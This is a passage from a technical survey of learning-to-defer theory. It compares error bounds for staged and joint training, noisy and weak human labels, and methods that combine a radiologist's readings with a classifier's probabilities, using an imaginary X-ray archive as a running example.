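Proposition 1 assumes away the main disadvantage of staged learning. If H contains the best possible classifier, staged and joint learning reach the same error with unlimited data. Theorem 1 in the same paper, the source of the limits on the gap in the first section, covers classes that may lack it. It concerns the quantity

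Δ(d_H, d_R) = inf over classes, sup over populations and humans, of [ staged error − joint error ],

where both systems have unlimited data. "Inf" means choosing the pair of classes, among all those with the given VC dimensions, that makes the worst gap as small as possible. "Sup" means then choosing the population and human that make the gap as large as possible. In the worked example, the limits of 1/(d_H + 1) and d_R/d_H put Δ between about 1 and 10 percentage points.

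A small example shows where the lower limit comes from. Suppose the classifier and the rejector are each a single cut-off on an X-ray's opacity score, in either direction, so both have VC dimension 2. Patients with low or high scores are healthy, and those with middle scores have pneumonia. The three groups are almost equally common, with high scores slightly rarer. A single cut-off can classify any two groups correctly but not all three, so a classifier trained for overall accuracy misclassifies the high scores. If the radiologist is wrong on exactly that group, no rejector can lower the error, and the staged system's error is just under 1/3. A joint learner defers the low scores to her and classifies the other two groups correctly, for an error of zero.

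The most accurate cut-off here is also almost 1/3 worse than the best possible classifier, which makes no errors. The gap therefore equals a, the amount added to the staged bound when H lacks the best possible classifier, so the bound would not hold in general with a smaller amount. In the worked example, the extra diagnosed X-rays lower the classifier's term by 0.28, so the staged bound stays below the joint one as long as a is less than 0.28.

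The paper states the lower bound for every class of classifiers, but the construction needs a class that can match the labels on any d_H of some d_H + 1 inputs but not on all of them at once. Linear classifiers meet this condition. It fails for a class that can give any diagnoses to 100 listed X-rays but calls every other X-ray healthy. This class has VC dimension 100, but fitting one X-ray never interferes with fitting another, so staged and joint learning choose equally good classifiers and the gap is always zero. Because Δ refers to the most favourable classes, the lower bound fails unless the theorem excludes classes like this one.

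The upper limit also may not hold for a hospital's own models, because Charusaie and colleagues prove it only for a class whose rules can output 1 on a limited number of inputs. Linear classifiers on 99 features have d_H = 100, and linear rejectors on nine of those features have d_R = 10, so d_R/d_H is 10%. If patients differ on only one of the nine, both rules reduce to cut-offs, and the opacity example gives a gap of almost 33 percentage points.

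### Bounds for surrogate losses

Proposition 1 applies to learners that find the lowest training error exactly, but most practical methods minimise a surrogate loss. Charusaie and colleagues show that, with two diagnoses and a loss that counts only errors, a system whose error exceeds the best possible by x has a Mozannar–Sontag surrogate loss at least x²/32 above its minimum. To guarantee an error within 10 percentage points of the best, training must therefore bring the surrogate within about 0.0003 of its minimum. Ignoring logarithms, the number of cases needed for an error within ε of the best grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so halving the guaranteed gap takes 16 times as many cases instead of four.

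Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove guarantees of this kind for systems with several experts, under both joint and staged training. They bound the excess deferral error by a function of the excess surrogate loss, with corrections for the limits of the model class. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* extends the approach to regression, where the answer is a number instead of a category. These results improve the step from surrogate loss to system error, but when the loss penalizes deferring to an expert whose answer is wrong, calculating it on a training case still requires the true label.

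Mao and colleagues also give stronger guarantees under low-noise assumptions, which limit how often the best choice is nearly tied with another. These assumptions can also make the error fall faster as the number of cases grows. Suppose that on every kind of X-ray either the radiologist or the classifier is more accurate by at least g, and that the class of rejectors contains the ideal one. Textbook theory then gives a gap for the rejector of order d_R/(g·n_l) instead of √(d_R/n_l), where the sample size is still n_l. With d_R = 10, n_l = 1,000 and g = 0.2, this is 0.05 instead of 0.10.

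### Which terms human predictions could reduce

The first hospital's archive has the opposite pattern, with 2,000 fully observed cases and 98,000 that have a reading but no diagnosis. A term in the bound can fall as n_u grows only if the learner can calculate the corresponding loss from x and m alone.

| Term | Loss to calculate for each case | Available from (x, m)? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's complexity | 1{h(x) ≠ y} | no |
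| Rejector's complexity | 1{h(x) ≠ y} − 1{m ≠ y} | only where h(x) = m |
| Human's mistakes | 1{m ≠ y} | no |
| Confidence term | the classifier's and human's losses above | no |

Every loss contains the true label y, so no term in the bound can use n_u in place of n_l without a further assumption. Staged learning would also require splitting the 2,000 diagnoses between the classifier and the rejector, because its proof requires a separate sample for each. With 1,000 cases each, their complexity terms would be about 1.4 times as large as with all 2,000.

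The hospital can still use the 98,000 X-rays to help calculate the bound, because Rademacher complexity depends only on the inputs and coin flips. It could draw 49 separate batches of 2,000 X-rays, flip coins for each batch, and average how well its classifiers fit the flips. This would estimate the complexity at n = 2,000 for its own patients, and the estimate would usually be smaller than the figure from the VC formula. The bound would still use n = 2,000 rather than n = 98,000, because the classifier would have only 2,000 diagnoses to learn from.

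The proof by Charusaie and colleagues splits the difference in the table's second row into two parts, so it doesn't use the fact that only disagreements matter. Keeping the difference whole would replace both terms that involve the rejector's complexity with one term of order √(D·d_R/n_l), the rate from the previous section.

With the archive's 30% human error rate, 34% disagreement and d_R = 10, the two original terms sum to 0.51 and the single term is 0.08. Both figures include the factor of 2. This improvement also does not depend on the extra readings.

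An assumption about how readings relate to diagnoses could reduce the bound more. With d_H = 100, the classifier's term would fall from 0.22 to 0.03 if the assumption made the 98,000 readings as useful as confirmed diagnoses for training the classifier. To lower the rejector's term in the same way, the assumption would also have to determine how often the radiologist is wrong on each kind of X-ray.

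## Error bounds when many human predictions stand in for true labels

The deferral bound can't use the 98,000 extra readings, because every loss in it involves the true label. A hospital can use them if it assumes a fixed relationship between readings and diagnoses. Each reading is then a weak label, a cheap but sometimes wrong substitute for the true one. Most of the relevant theorems come from research on noisy labels, which covers how to train a classifier but not how to decide whether the classifier or a human should answer.

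### Errors that depend only on the true diagnosis

The most common assumption is class-dependent noise. The radiologist reads healthy patients as having pneumonia at a rate ρ0 and misses pneumonia at a rate ρ1, whatever else the X-ray shows. A reading of pneumonia then comes either from a false alarm or from a correct detection, so

P(m=1|x) = ρ0 · P(y=0|x) + (1 − ρ1) · P(y=1|x) = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) · P(y=1|x).

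The 98,000 readings can teach a model the left-hand side. If the hospital knows the two rates, and they add up to less than 1, it can solve for the probability of disease:

P(y=1|x) = ( P(m=1|x) − ρ0 ) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

For example, if both rates are 20% and she reads 68% of a certain kind of X-ray as pneumonia, then 0.48/0.6, or 80%, of those patients have it. The assumption also settles the earlier question about the shadow that she reads as pneumonia 90% of the time. If she makes no errors, 90% of those patients have pneumonia, and if both rates are 10%, all of them do.

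In the 2,000 cases with confirmed diagnoses, the share of healthy patients whom she read as sick estimates ρ0, and the share of sick patients whom she read as healthy estimates ρ1. If half the patients are sick and both rates are 20%, each estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If only a tenth are sick, the standard error of the ρ1 estimate is 2.8 points. Because the rates are the same for every kind of X-ray, diagnoses for one kind help estimate the rates for all the others.

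A hospital could estimate the rates without any diagnoses if some X-rays made the disease certain, because every reading of "healthy" on those X-rays would be a mistake. Older methods look for the single X-ray that a model considers most likely to be read as pneumonia, so the model's probability for that X-ray must be accurate. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that, with 10 features and a modest smoothness assumption, the error of such estimates falls only as n^(−1/12), where n is the number of readings. This factor is still 0.38 with 98,000 readings. They instead select a group of X-rays that nearly all have the same reading and count the exceptions, which gives an error of order 1/√n plus a bias.

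The bias depends on how pure a group of patients the data contain. At error rates of 20%, if the purest group still contained 3% healthy patients, the guarantee would allow the estimated rate to be off by 10 percentage points. The method would also count uncertainty about the disease as reader error. If 90% of patients with the clearest signs had pneumonia and the radiologist read them all correctly, the method would estimate that she misses one case in ten. Using a few hundred confirmed diagnoses avoids this problem.

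### With equal error rates, the rejector is a threshold

If ρ0 and ρ1 both equal ρ, the radiologist is right with probability 1 − ρ on every X-ray. The ideal rule then becomes a threshold on the classifier's confidence: defer when

max P(y|x) ≤ 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 0.2, the hospital defers whenever the classifier is at most 80% sure. This happens when P(m=1|x), the probability that a reading is 1, lies between 2ρ(1 − ρ) = 32% and 1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ) = 68%. This is learning with rejection, with ρ as the penalty for deferring, and the hospital doesn't have to fit a separate rejector.

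If a radiologist's false-alarm and miss rates differ, the range of probabilities for which to defer is not centered on 50%. For example, a radiologist who raises false alarms on 4% of healthy patients and misses 20% of sick ones should get the X-rays on which the probability of pneumonia is between about 5% and 83%.

Equal rates also mean that the classifier needs no true labels. If most readings are positive for pneumonia, then most of the patients have it, as Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) note in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. The rejector still needs ρ, because its threshold depends on ρ. When the rates differ, the classifier needs them too. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive the correct cut-off for P(m=1|x), which is (1 + ρ0 − ρ1)/2. For the radiologist with rates of 4% and 20%, the cut-off is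 42%. A classifier that used 50% would predict pneumonia only when the probability of pneumonia exceeded about 61%.

### How many human predictions equal one true label

Suppose 52% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia, which is 2 percentage points above an even split. If ρ = 0.2, the radiologist reads pneumonia on 51.2% of them, so the gap in the readings is only 1.2 points. The number of cases needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to its square, so the hospital needs (2/1.2)², or about 2.8, readings to learn as much as from one diagnosis. In general, it needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² readings per diagnosis.

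A corrected loss achieves this rate for whole classes of models. It adjusts the penalty for each reading so that the average over the radiologist's errors equals the loss on the true label. With ρ = 0.2, a classifier gets a penalty of 4/3 for disagreeing with a reading and −1/3 for agreeing. When the classifier is right, it disagrees with 20% of readings, so its average penalty is 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0. When it is wrong, it disagrees with 80%, and the average is 1. The corrected loss has a range of 1/(1 − 2ρ) instead of 1, and the sampling error grows in proportion.

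Natarajan and colleagues proved a bound for this method in which the classifier's complexity term is divided by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1. The printed confidence term is not divided by this factor but should be, because the corrected loss has a wider range. On a synthetic dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted.

The next table applies the exchange rate to the archive, with classifiers of VC dimension 100 as in the previous section. The last column is √(d_H/n_u)/(1 − 2ρ), omitting constants and logarithmic factors. For comparison, the 2,000 diagnoses alone give a classifier term of 0.22.

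| Human error rate ρ | Readings per true label | Value of 98,000 readings, in true labels | Classifier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 62,720 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 35,280 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 15,680 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 25 | 3,920 | 0.16 |
| 45% | 100 | 980 | 0.32 |

Replacing one true diagnosis takes more readings where the diagnosis is clearer, because true labels then vary little while readings still contain the radiologist's errors. At ρ = 0.2, estimating P(y=1|x) takes 3.8 readings per diagnosis where that probability is 80%, the threshold for deferral, and about 10 where it is 95%.

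van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, bound the error for mixtures of clean and noisy labels. Comparing their upper bounds for clean and noisy data gives exchange rates of only 1.8 at ρ = 0.2 and 9 at ρ = 0.4. These figures are lower because they measure a loss by its largest absolute value instead of its range, which makes the bound for clean labels looser. In the example of the slight lean, the true figures are 2.8 and 25.

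Their bound for mixtures gives every case the same weight, which can make extra data harmful. At ρ = 0.4, adding 2,000 equally weighted readings to 2,000 diagnoses leaves the hospital with the equivalent of about 300 diagnoses, because the corrected readings are much noisier than the clean labels. With equal weights, adding readings helps only when there are more than 23 per diagnosis. If each reading instead gets a weight of (1 − 2ρ)² relative to a diagnosis, the 2,000 readings add the equivalent of 80 diagnoses, for a total of 2,080.

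### Why deferral needs accurate probabilities

A model can classify an X-ray correctly as long as its estimated probability of pneumonia is on the right side of 50%, but to defer correctly, its confidence must also be on the right side of 1 − ρ. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia and ρ = 0.2. A model that estimates 90% predicts the more likely class but keeps the case when it should defer, so the system is wrong on 40% of these patients instead of 20%.

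The corrected loss for right and wrong classes does not reward accurate probabilities, so the hospital needs a proper loss, such as squared error, whose average is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. For squared error, the excess over the minimum average loss equals the mean squared difference between the estimated and true P(m=1|x), so the root-mean-square error in the probability is the square root of the excess loss. The guarantee for the Mozannar–Sontag surrogate loss in the previous section also involves the square root of the excess loss, as does a newer guarantee in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026).

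Because of the square root, the model class must also contain the true P(m=1|x) if the error is to be small. For a general class, the standard bound on the excess loss is of order √(d_H/n_u). With d_H = 100 and 98,000 readings, this is 0.032, which allows an error of 0.18 in P(m=1|x) and, at ρ = 0.2, 0.30 in P(y=1|x). Errors of that size are too large for a threshold at 80% to be of much use. If the class contains the true P(m=1|x), textbook theory gives an excess squared error of order d_H/n_u instead, and the error in P(y=1|x) falls to about 0.05. If it does not, some error remains however many readings there are.

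Even a good model of the disease can fail this condition. A logistic regression curve runs from 0 to 1, but P(m=1|x) stays between ρ and 1 − ρ. The hospital should therefore use the model to predict P(y=1|x), convert this to P(m=1|x) with the noise formula, and compare the result with the readings.

### A combined bound

No published bound appears to cover learning to defer from many human predictions and few true labels. The closest results assume different data. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* gives a finite-sample guarantee for several experts, but requires a single sample of fully observed cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses the reverse problem, limiting how many expert predictions a learner has to request. When some model fits perfectly, the number of requests grows roughly as the square root of the number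 of cases.

The results on noisy labels are enough to derive a bound for equal error rates. Let q(x) be P(m=1|x), and let q̂ and ρ̂ be the hospital's estimates of q and ρ. The system makes a wrong choice only if an estimate moves an X-ray across a threshold, and the cost of that choice is at most the distance to the threshold plus the distance by which the threshold itself moved. Adding these up, the system error exceeds the ideal by at most about

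2 · E|q̂(x) − q(x)| / (1 − 2ρ) + 2 · |ρ̂ − ρ|.

The readings control the first term and the confirmed diagnoses control the second. If the class of models contains q, the sum is of order

√(d_H/n_u) / (1 − 2ρ) + 1/√n_l.

Under class-dependent noise, the classifier's term shrinks as cases with only a reading are added, whereas in Proposition 1 of Charusaie and colleagues it shrank with cases that had only a diagnosis. The rejector's complexity no longer appears in the bound, because the 2,000 diagnoses only have to determine a single number. For linear rejectors on 500 features and 34% disagreement, the rate without the noise assumption was √(0.34 × 501/2,000), or 0.29. With the assumption, the second term is 0.02.

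In practice, an error in ρ̂ usually raises the system error by much less than that. At ρ = 0.2, the rate estimated from the 2,000 diagnoses is accurate to within about 0.9 percentage points, and an error of that size moves the threshold by about 1.8 points of confidence. If each point of confidence near the threshold contains 1% of the X-rays, the system error rises by less than 0.02 points.

This is consistent with the earlier result that some populations need thousands of diagnoses no matter how many readings there are. The radiologist in that example always answers 1, so ρ0 is 1, ρ1 is 0, and the denominator 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 is zero.

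### When the human's accuracy varies within a class

The assumption fails if, among patients with the same diagnosis, some X-rays are harder to read than others. Suppose half the X-rays are sharp and half are blurred. The radiologist is wrong on 5% of the sharp ones and 35% of the blurred ones, for both sick and healthy patients. Her overall error rate is 20%, and the hospital assumes that this rate applies to every X-ray.

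| | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 85% | 75% |
| Classifier's error if it predicts pneumonia | 15% | 25% |
| Radiologist's error | 5% | 35% |
| Readings of pneumonia | 81.5% | 57.5% |
| Estimated share with pneumonia | 100% | 62.5% |
| Who answers under the 80% threshold | classifier | radiologist |
| Who should answer | radiologist | classifier |

Both decisions are wrong. The system error is 25%, compared with 20% for the radiologist alone, 20% for the classifier alone and 15% for the ideal rule. Collecting more readings or estimating separate rates for sick and healthy patients would not change either decision.

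The mistake leads the classifier to keep the cases the radiologist is best at and send her the ones she is worst at. Her readings are more consistent where she is accurate, and the correction treats consistent readings as certainty about the disease and inconsistent ones as uncertainty about it. The noise model is therefore least reliable when human accuracy varies most, which is also when learning to defer has the most to gain.

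Despite the same error, the classifier still makes the best prediction it can, which is pneumonia for both kinds of X-ray. This may be why, as de Juan and colleagues report, the class-dependent model works well in practice even where noise may vary between cases. These results are weak evidence that the model also works for rejectors.

In this example, the hospital could detect the problem from the readings alone. If the radiologist missed 20% of pneumonia cases on every kind of X-ray, she could not read pneumonia on more than 80% of any kind, but she reads it on 81.5% of the sharp ones. In less extreme examples, the hospital would have to use the confirmed diagnoses to compare her error rates across kinds of X-ray. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) warns that little can be concluded when error rates depend on the features,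 unless that dependence is known or can be learned from a set of fully observed cases.

With 1,000 diagnoses for each kind, the hospital could easily tell a 5% error rate from a 35% one. But if it divided the archive into 100 kinds, it would have only 20 diagnoses for each, and a 20% error rate would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. With K kinds, the second term of the combined bound becomes √(K/n_l), so learning a complex rejector again requires a large n_l.

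The number of kinds the hospital needs depends on the human. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that a rejector's probabilities must be accurate within groups small enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the model is. They find that this becomes harder as the human's expertise grows, and impossible when she relies on information the system cannot observe. For example, a radiologist who consults the medical records may be excellent on one patient and poor on another whose X-ray looks the same. A rejector that receives only the X-ray can at best learn her average accuracy on the two.

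### Weak labels with predictable errors

Class-dependent noise makes the human's errors unpredictable from the X-ray once the diagnosis is known. Other theorems on weak labels require nearly the opposite.

Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, analyse a procedure with two steps. A model first learns to predict the weak labels, and in doing so builds features of the input. A small model then learns the true labels from the input and those features. If the error of the first step falls as n_u^(−α) and n_u grows at least as fast as n_l^β, the excess loss on the true labels is, for categorical weak labels, of order

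(log n_l)/n_l + 1/n_l^(αβ).

The usual rate is 1/√n_l. With α = 1/2, the procedure reaches 1/n_l, up to a logarithmic factor, when the number of weak labels grows as n_l². For 2,000 diagnoses, this means about four million readings. With 98,000 readings, the second term is about 0.003, ignoring constants, which is well below the usual rate of 0.022. The bound grows with the number of parameters in the small model but not with the complexity of the feature model, so the feature model can be a large network.

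The result depends on three conditions. The central one is, roughly, that the input and the ideal features together almost determine the true label. The second is that changing the features without changing the predicted weak label barely affects the loss for the true label. The third is that some model can predict the weak labels from the input almost perfectly. If none can, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove.

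That last condition excludes the radiologist with random errors, because no model can predict which 20% of her readings will be wrong. A radiologist whose readings, including the mistakes, are determined by the X-ray does satisfy it. But such a radiologist knows nothing that the X-ray does not show, so the best possible classifier would never need to defer to her. The fast rate can help train a classifier, but in the cases that the theorem covers most clearly, the only reason to defer is that the classifier falls short of the best possible one.

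The results of experiments by Robinson and colleagues were less sensitive to this condition. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the exponent γ in an error that falls as n_l^(−γ). Without weak labels, γ was about 0.45. When the number of weak labels grew with the square of n_l, γ rose to 0.97 if the weak labels came from a network with 90% accuracy, and to 0.81 if about one in ten had a random error. At γ = 0.81, doubling the true labels cut the error by 43%, compared with 27% without weak labels, although each doubling also quadrupled the number of weak labels.

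*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) studies a learner that chooses which true labels to buy. In its example, a medical resident provides cheap labels and a physician provides expensive but correct ones. The learner trains a difference classifier to predict where the two will disagree, then asks the physician about those cases and uses the resident's labels for the rest.

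A difference classifier is similar to the rejector, since both have to learn where the human is wrong. The rejector also has to compare the human with the classifier, because a case she often gets wrong should still go to her if the classifier does worse on it. The difference classifier selects which labels to use in training, and the rejector later decides who answers new cases.

Missed differences are the main danger because each one puts a wrong label into the training data, and more data of the same kind would not correct the bias. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore require the difference classifier to miss very few differences and, within that limit, to flag as few cases as possible. They also train it only on cases where the remaining candidate classifiers disagree, since the learner needs no labels elsewhere.

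If a suitable difference classifier exists, the final classifier has error within ε of ν, the lowest error in its class. The number of true labels needed grows as ν/ε for the difference classifier and as (ν/ε)² for the final classifier. At ε = ν/10, these factors are 10 and 100, so the difference classifier needs fewer true labels unless its class is much more complex. In an example with linear rules on 100 features, the main term in the number of true labels is about a tenth of what it would be without the resident, provided the difference classifier flags at most a fraction ν of cases.

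The physician can be asked less often only if the resident's errors are concentrated in recognisable kinds of cases. If the resident is wrong on a random 20% of cases, the only rule that misses few differences between their labels is to ask the physician every time. Zhang and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their method does poorly with random errors.

### Using human predictions without modelling their errors

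Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, remove the requirement that some known class of rules can predict the differences. Their loss uses the reading m for every case and corrects it wherever the learner has bought the true label:

1{h(x) ≠ m} + w · ( 1{h(x) ≠ y} − 1{h(x) ≠ m} ).

For cases with a true label, the weight w is one divided by the probability of buying that label. For all other cases, w is zero. If the hospital had bought diagnoses for 2,000 cases chosen at random from 100,000, w would be 50 for each of those 2,000. On average, the corrections cancel the bias from the readings, whatever errors the radiologist makes. In the earlier example, the classifier disagrees with 34% of readings but is wrong on only 10% of cases, so the average correction is −24 percentage points, which brings the estimate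 to the true error rate of 10%.

The theorem about savings assumes that the weak labeller's error rate varies little within the region where the candidate classifiers still disagree. If the rate is 10% throughout that region, the main part of the number of true labels needed falls to about a tenth of what it would be without weak labels. The learner also needs some true labels to measure the error rate. If the weak labels are poor, it stops using them, so the total stays within a constant factor of the number needed without them.

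Chen and colleagues tested a practical version on images of handwritten digits with added noise. With accurate artificial weak labels, it reduced the number of true labels needed by up to 80%. When the weak labels came from networks trained on other kinds of image corruption, it needed about 40% as many true labels as random selection, and 56% as many as an active learner without weak labels.

The same loss can be used to measure how much the noise assumption helps. Suppose training must select one of two classifiers of similar accuracy, and the radiologist's error rate is e on cases where the classifiers disagree. With plentiful readings, the correction is zero when she is right and twice the usual size when she is wrong, so the number of true labels needed is about 4e times the number needed without readings. The hospital therefore needs a fifth as many true labels at e = 5%, but 20% more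 at e = 30%. Giving the readings a weight of 1 − 2e changes the factor to 4e(1 − e), which is 0.84 at e = 30%. The readings then reduce the number of true labels needed by 16%, whereas under class-dependent noise the 98,000 readings would have been worth 15,680 additional true labels.

With two possible diagnoses, this method does not reduce the number of confirmed diagnoses the rejector needs. Whenever the radiologist and the classifier disagree, using her readings as labels counts her as right, as it did when her readings filled in the missing diagnoses. The comparison between them therefore depends only on the confirmed diagnoses.

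## Experiments where human predictions are plentiful and true labels are few or absent

The experiments closest to the imaginary X-ray archive use many human predictions and few or no true labels. In all of them, the researchers build a substitute for the missing labels at least partly from the humans' answers. The experiments differ mainly in how many humans answer each case and what else the researchers assume about those humans.

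### Combining a human's answer with a classifier's probabilities

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, studied a human who gives one answer per case and a classifier that gives a probability for every possible answer. Their system does not choose between the two. It merges them into a new set of probabilities:

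P(y = j | m = i, classifier's output) ∝ φ_ij · p_j(x)

Here p_j(x) is the classifier's probability for label j, and φ_ij is the probability that the human answers i when the true label is j. Together, the φ_ij form the human's confusion matrix. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a 70% chance of pneumonia, and a radiologist reads it as healthy. The radiologist is wrong on 20% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The score for pneumonia is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the score for healthy is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The combined probability of pneumonia is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%, so the system answers "healthy".

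The formula assumes that, among cases with the same true label, the human's answer is independent of the classifier's output. This follows from the previous section's assumption of class-dependent noise. The formula also needs accurate probabilities, but neural networks are often overconfident, so Kerrigan and colleagues first calibrate the classifier by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. They fit the temperature T, a single number, to data.

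The experiments tested the method on two image collections. CIFAR-10H has labels from about 50 people for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. ImageNet-16H has photographs in 16 categories at four levels of distortion. For each image, one randomly drawn label served as the human prediction. The classifiers had already been trained on other images with true labels. The next table gives error rates when about 5,000 fully observed images were available to fit the combination.

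| Images and classifier | Human | Classifier | Combined, without probabilities | Combined, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.6% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet-16H, least distorted, VGG-19 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet-16H, most distorted, VGG-19 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 19.6% |

The fourth column uses only the classifier's predicted label for each image, along with a confusion matrix for the classifier. On CIFAR-10H, this was no better than using the human or the classifier alone, whichever was more accurate. The benefit came from the classifier's confidence on each image, which a rejector also needs.

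The independence assumption held well on CIFAR-10H and less well on ImageNet-16H. A measure of dependence that would be zero if the assumption held exactly was at most 0.04 on CIFAR-10H. On ImageNet-16H with VGG-19, it rose from 0.12 for the least distorted images to 0.31 for the most distorted, while the gain over the better of the two fell from 4.0 to 2.4 percentage points.

### How far ten true labels go

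CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so the system must estimate 100 confusion matrix entries and one temperature. Ten labelled images cannot determine 101 numbers, so Kerrigan and colleagues start from a prior that assumes the human is about as accurate as the classifier was on its training data and is equally likely to pick any of the wrong categories. With this prior, a handful of labelled images was enough for the combination to beat both the human and the classifier.

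Most of the improvement in calibration also came from the first ten labels. Calibration error is the average gap between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy. For ResNet-110, it fell from 5.2% to 3.0% with ten labels and was not noticeably lower with 5,000.

The prior works less well for a human who is often wrong. On the most distorted images, combining human predictions with those of the classifier GoogLeNet gave a calibration error of 11.3% with ten true labels and 8.0% with about 5,000. People mislabelled 40% of these images, so the prior probably overestimated their accuracy, and ten labels were too few to correct it.

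A more flexible method, logistic regression on the human's answer and the classifier's probabilities, did better on ImageNet-16H, but it needed several hundred labels to do so. A simpler method that describes the human by a single accuracy rate learned quickly but levelled off at a higher error rate.

### Estimating the human's errors without true labels

Kerrigan and colleagues also fitted the combination using human predictions alone. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), a method for fitting a model when one of its variables is hidden. Here the hidden variable is the true label. Dawid and Skene had used EM in 1979 to estimate several observers' error rates from their answers, and Kerrigan and colleagues replaced one observer with a classifier that gives probabilities. The algorithm has four steps:

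1. Guess the human's confusion matrix and the classifier's temperature.
2. For each case, use the combination formula to calculate the probability of every possible true label.
3. Treat those probabilities as fractional labels and re-estimate both quantities. The new φ_ij is the total weight on label j among cases the human called i, divided by the total weight on label j among all cases. The new temperature is the one that best fits the classifier to the fractional labels.
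4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 100 X-rays a 90% chance of pneumonia, and a radiologist reads pneumonia on 86 of them. Suppose also that her error rate is the same for sick and healthy patients, and that the first guess at it is 20%. The formula then gives each of the 14 X-rays she read as healthy a 69% chance of pneumonia, so together they count as 9.7 mistakes. Each of the other 86 has a 2.7% chance of being healthy, which adds 2.3 mistakes. The total is 12 mistakes in 100 readings, so the new estimate is 12%. The next two rounds give 9.0% and 7.5%, and the estimate eventually settles at 5%, the only error rate that would produce 86 readings of pneumonia on average.

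This calculation uses no diagnoses, but it does use the classifier's 90%, which the classifier learned from true labels. The CIFAR-10 classifiers learned from 50,000 true labels. The imaginary hospital would have to train its classifier on 2,000 diagnoses or on the readings. EM can also overestimate accuracy when the radiologist and the classifier tend to misread the same X-rays in the same way, because it counts their agreement as evidence that both are right.

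In the experiments, the EM version learned combinations that beat both the human and the classifier, though it needed more human predictions than the version with true labels. The hospital has cases with and without true labels, and it could run EM on all of them by holding the 2,000 known diagnoses fixed in step 2. Kerrigan and colleagues compared the two versions but did not test a mix of labeled and unlabeled cases.

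### From combining to deferring

With two possible diagnoses, combining and ideal deferral give the same answers if the formula's assumption holds and the human's false-alarm and miss rates add up to less than 1. On each X-ray, the combined answer either matches the radiologist's, whatever hers is, or doesn't depend on it. If she is wrong on 20% of cases, it matches hers whenever the classifier is less than 80% sure, which is the deferral threshold from the previous section. Deferral gives her less work, because she reads only the X-rays where her reading could change the answer, instead of all of them.

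With more than two possible diagnoses, combining the predictions of a classifier and a radiologist can produce an answer that neither gave. Suppose the classifier gives 50% to pneumonia, 40% to tuberculosis and 10% to healthy, and the radiologist reads the X-ray as healthy. If she reads 5% of pneumonia cases, 30% of tuberculosis cases and 90% of healthy cases as healthy, multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.025, 0.12 and 0.09. The combined answer is tuberculosis, whereas a deferral system could only choose pneumonia or healthy. With 10 or 16 categories, a deferral system using the same information would therefore probably make more errors than the combined systems in the table.

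The fitted quantities are still enough to build a rejector. The human's estimated chance of being right on a case is the sum of φ_jj · p_j(x) over all labels, and the classifier's is its largest p_j(x). A hospital could defer to the human whenever the human's estimated chance is at least as large as the classifier's. As in the example of sharp and blurred X-rays, this rejector would not account for a radiologist being better on one kind of image than on another, because it uses one confusion matrix for all images.

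### When the experts' own answers train the system

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, studied organisations that have no true labels, where the same fallible staff label the training data and later answer the deferred cases. They built on their 2021 method, in which a deferrer gives each expert and the classifier a weight that depends on the case. When the true label is known, training raises the weight of those who were right and lowers the weight of those who were wrong. Without true labels, training uses the system's own answer instead, which may be a weighted vote of everyone or the majority answer of a small committee.

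If most experts share a weakness, this substitute can preserve it. Suppose three-quarters of a company's content moderators are always right about posts in one dialect but guess on posts in another, and the remaining quarter have the opposite weakness. A moderator picked at random is right on 87.5% of posts in the first dialect and 62.5% in the second. Because the chosen moderator's answer becomes the label, training increases that moderator's weight whether the answer was right or wrong. Each group's weight grows in proportion to how often its members are chosen, so the groups' shares stay the same on average. Keswani and colleagues proved that the expected gap, here 25 percentage points, does not shrink with training.

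The proof covers a training rule that rewards only the chosen moderator, but the general rule also rewards everyone who gave the same answer. Under the general rule, the outcome depends on whether moderators make the same mistakes. If the guessers answer independently, a reliable moderator agrees with the label on 62.5% of posts in the second dialect and a guesser on 50%, so training gradually favours the reliable moderators. If the guessers all give the same answer, perhaps because they share a prejudice, they agree with the label on 87.5% of posts, and the bias grows.

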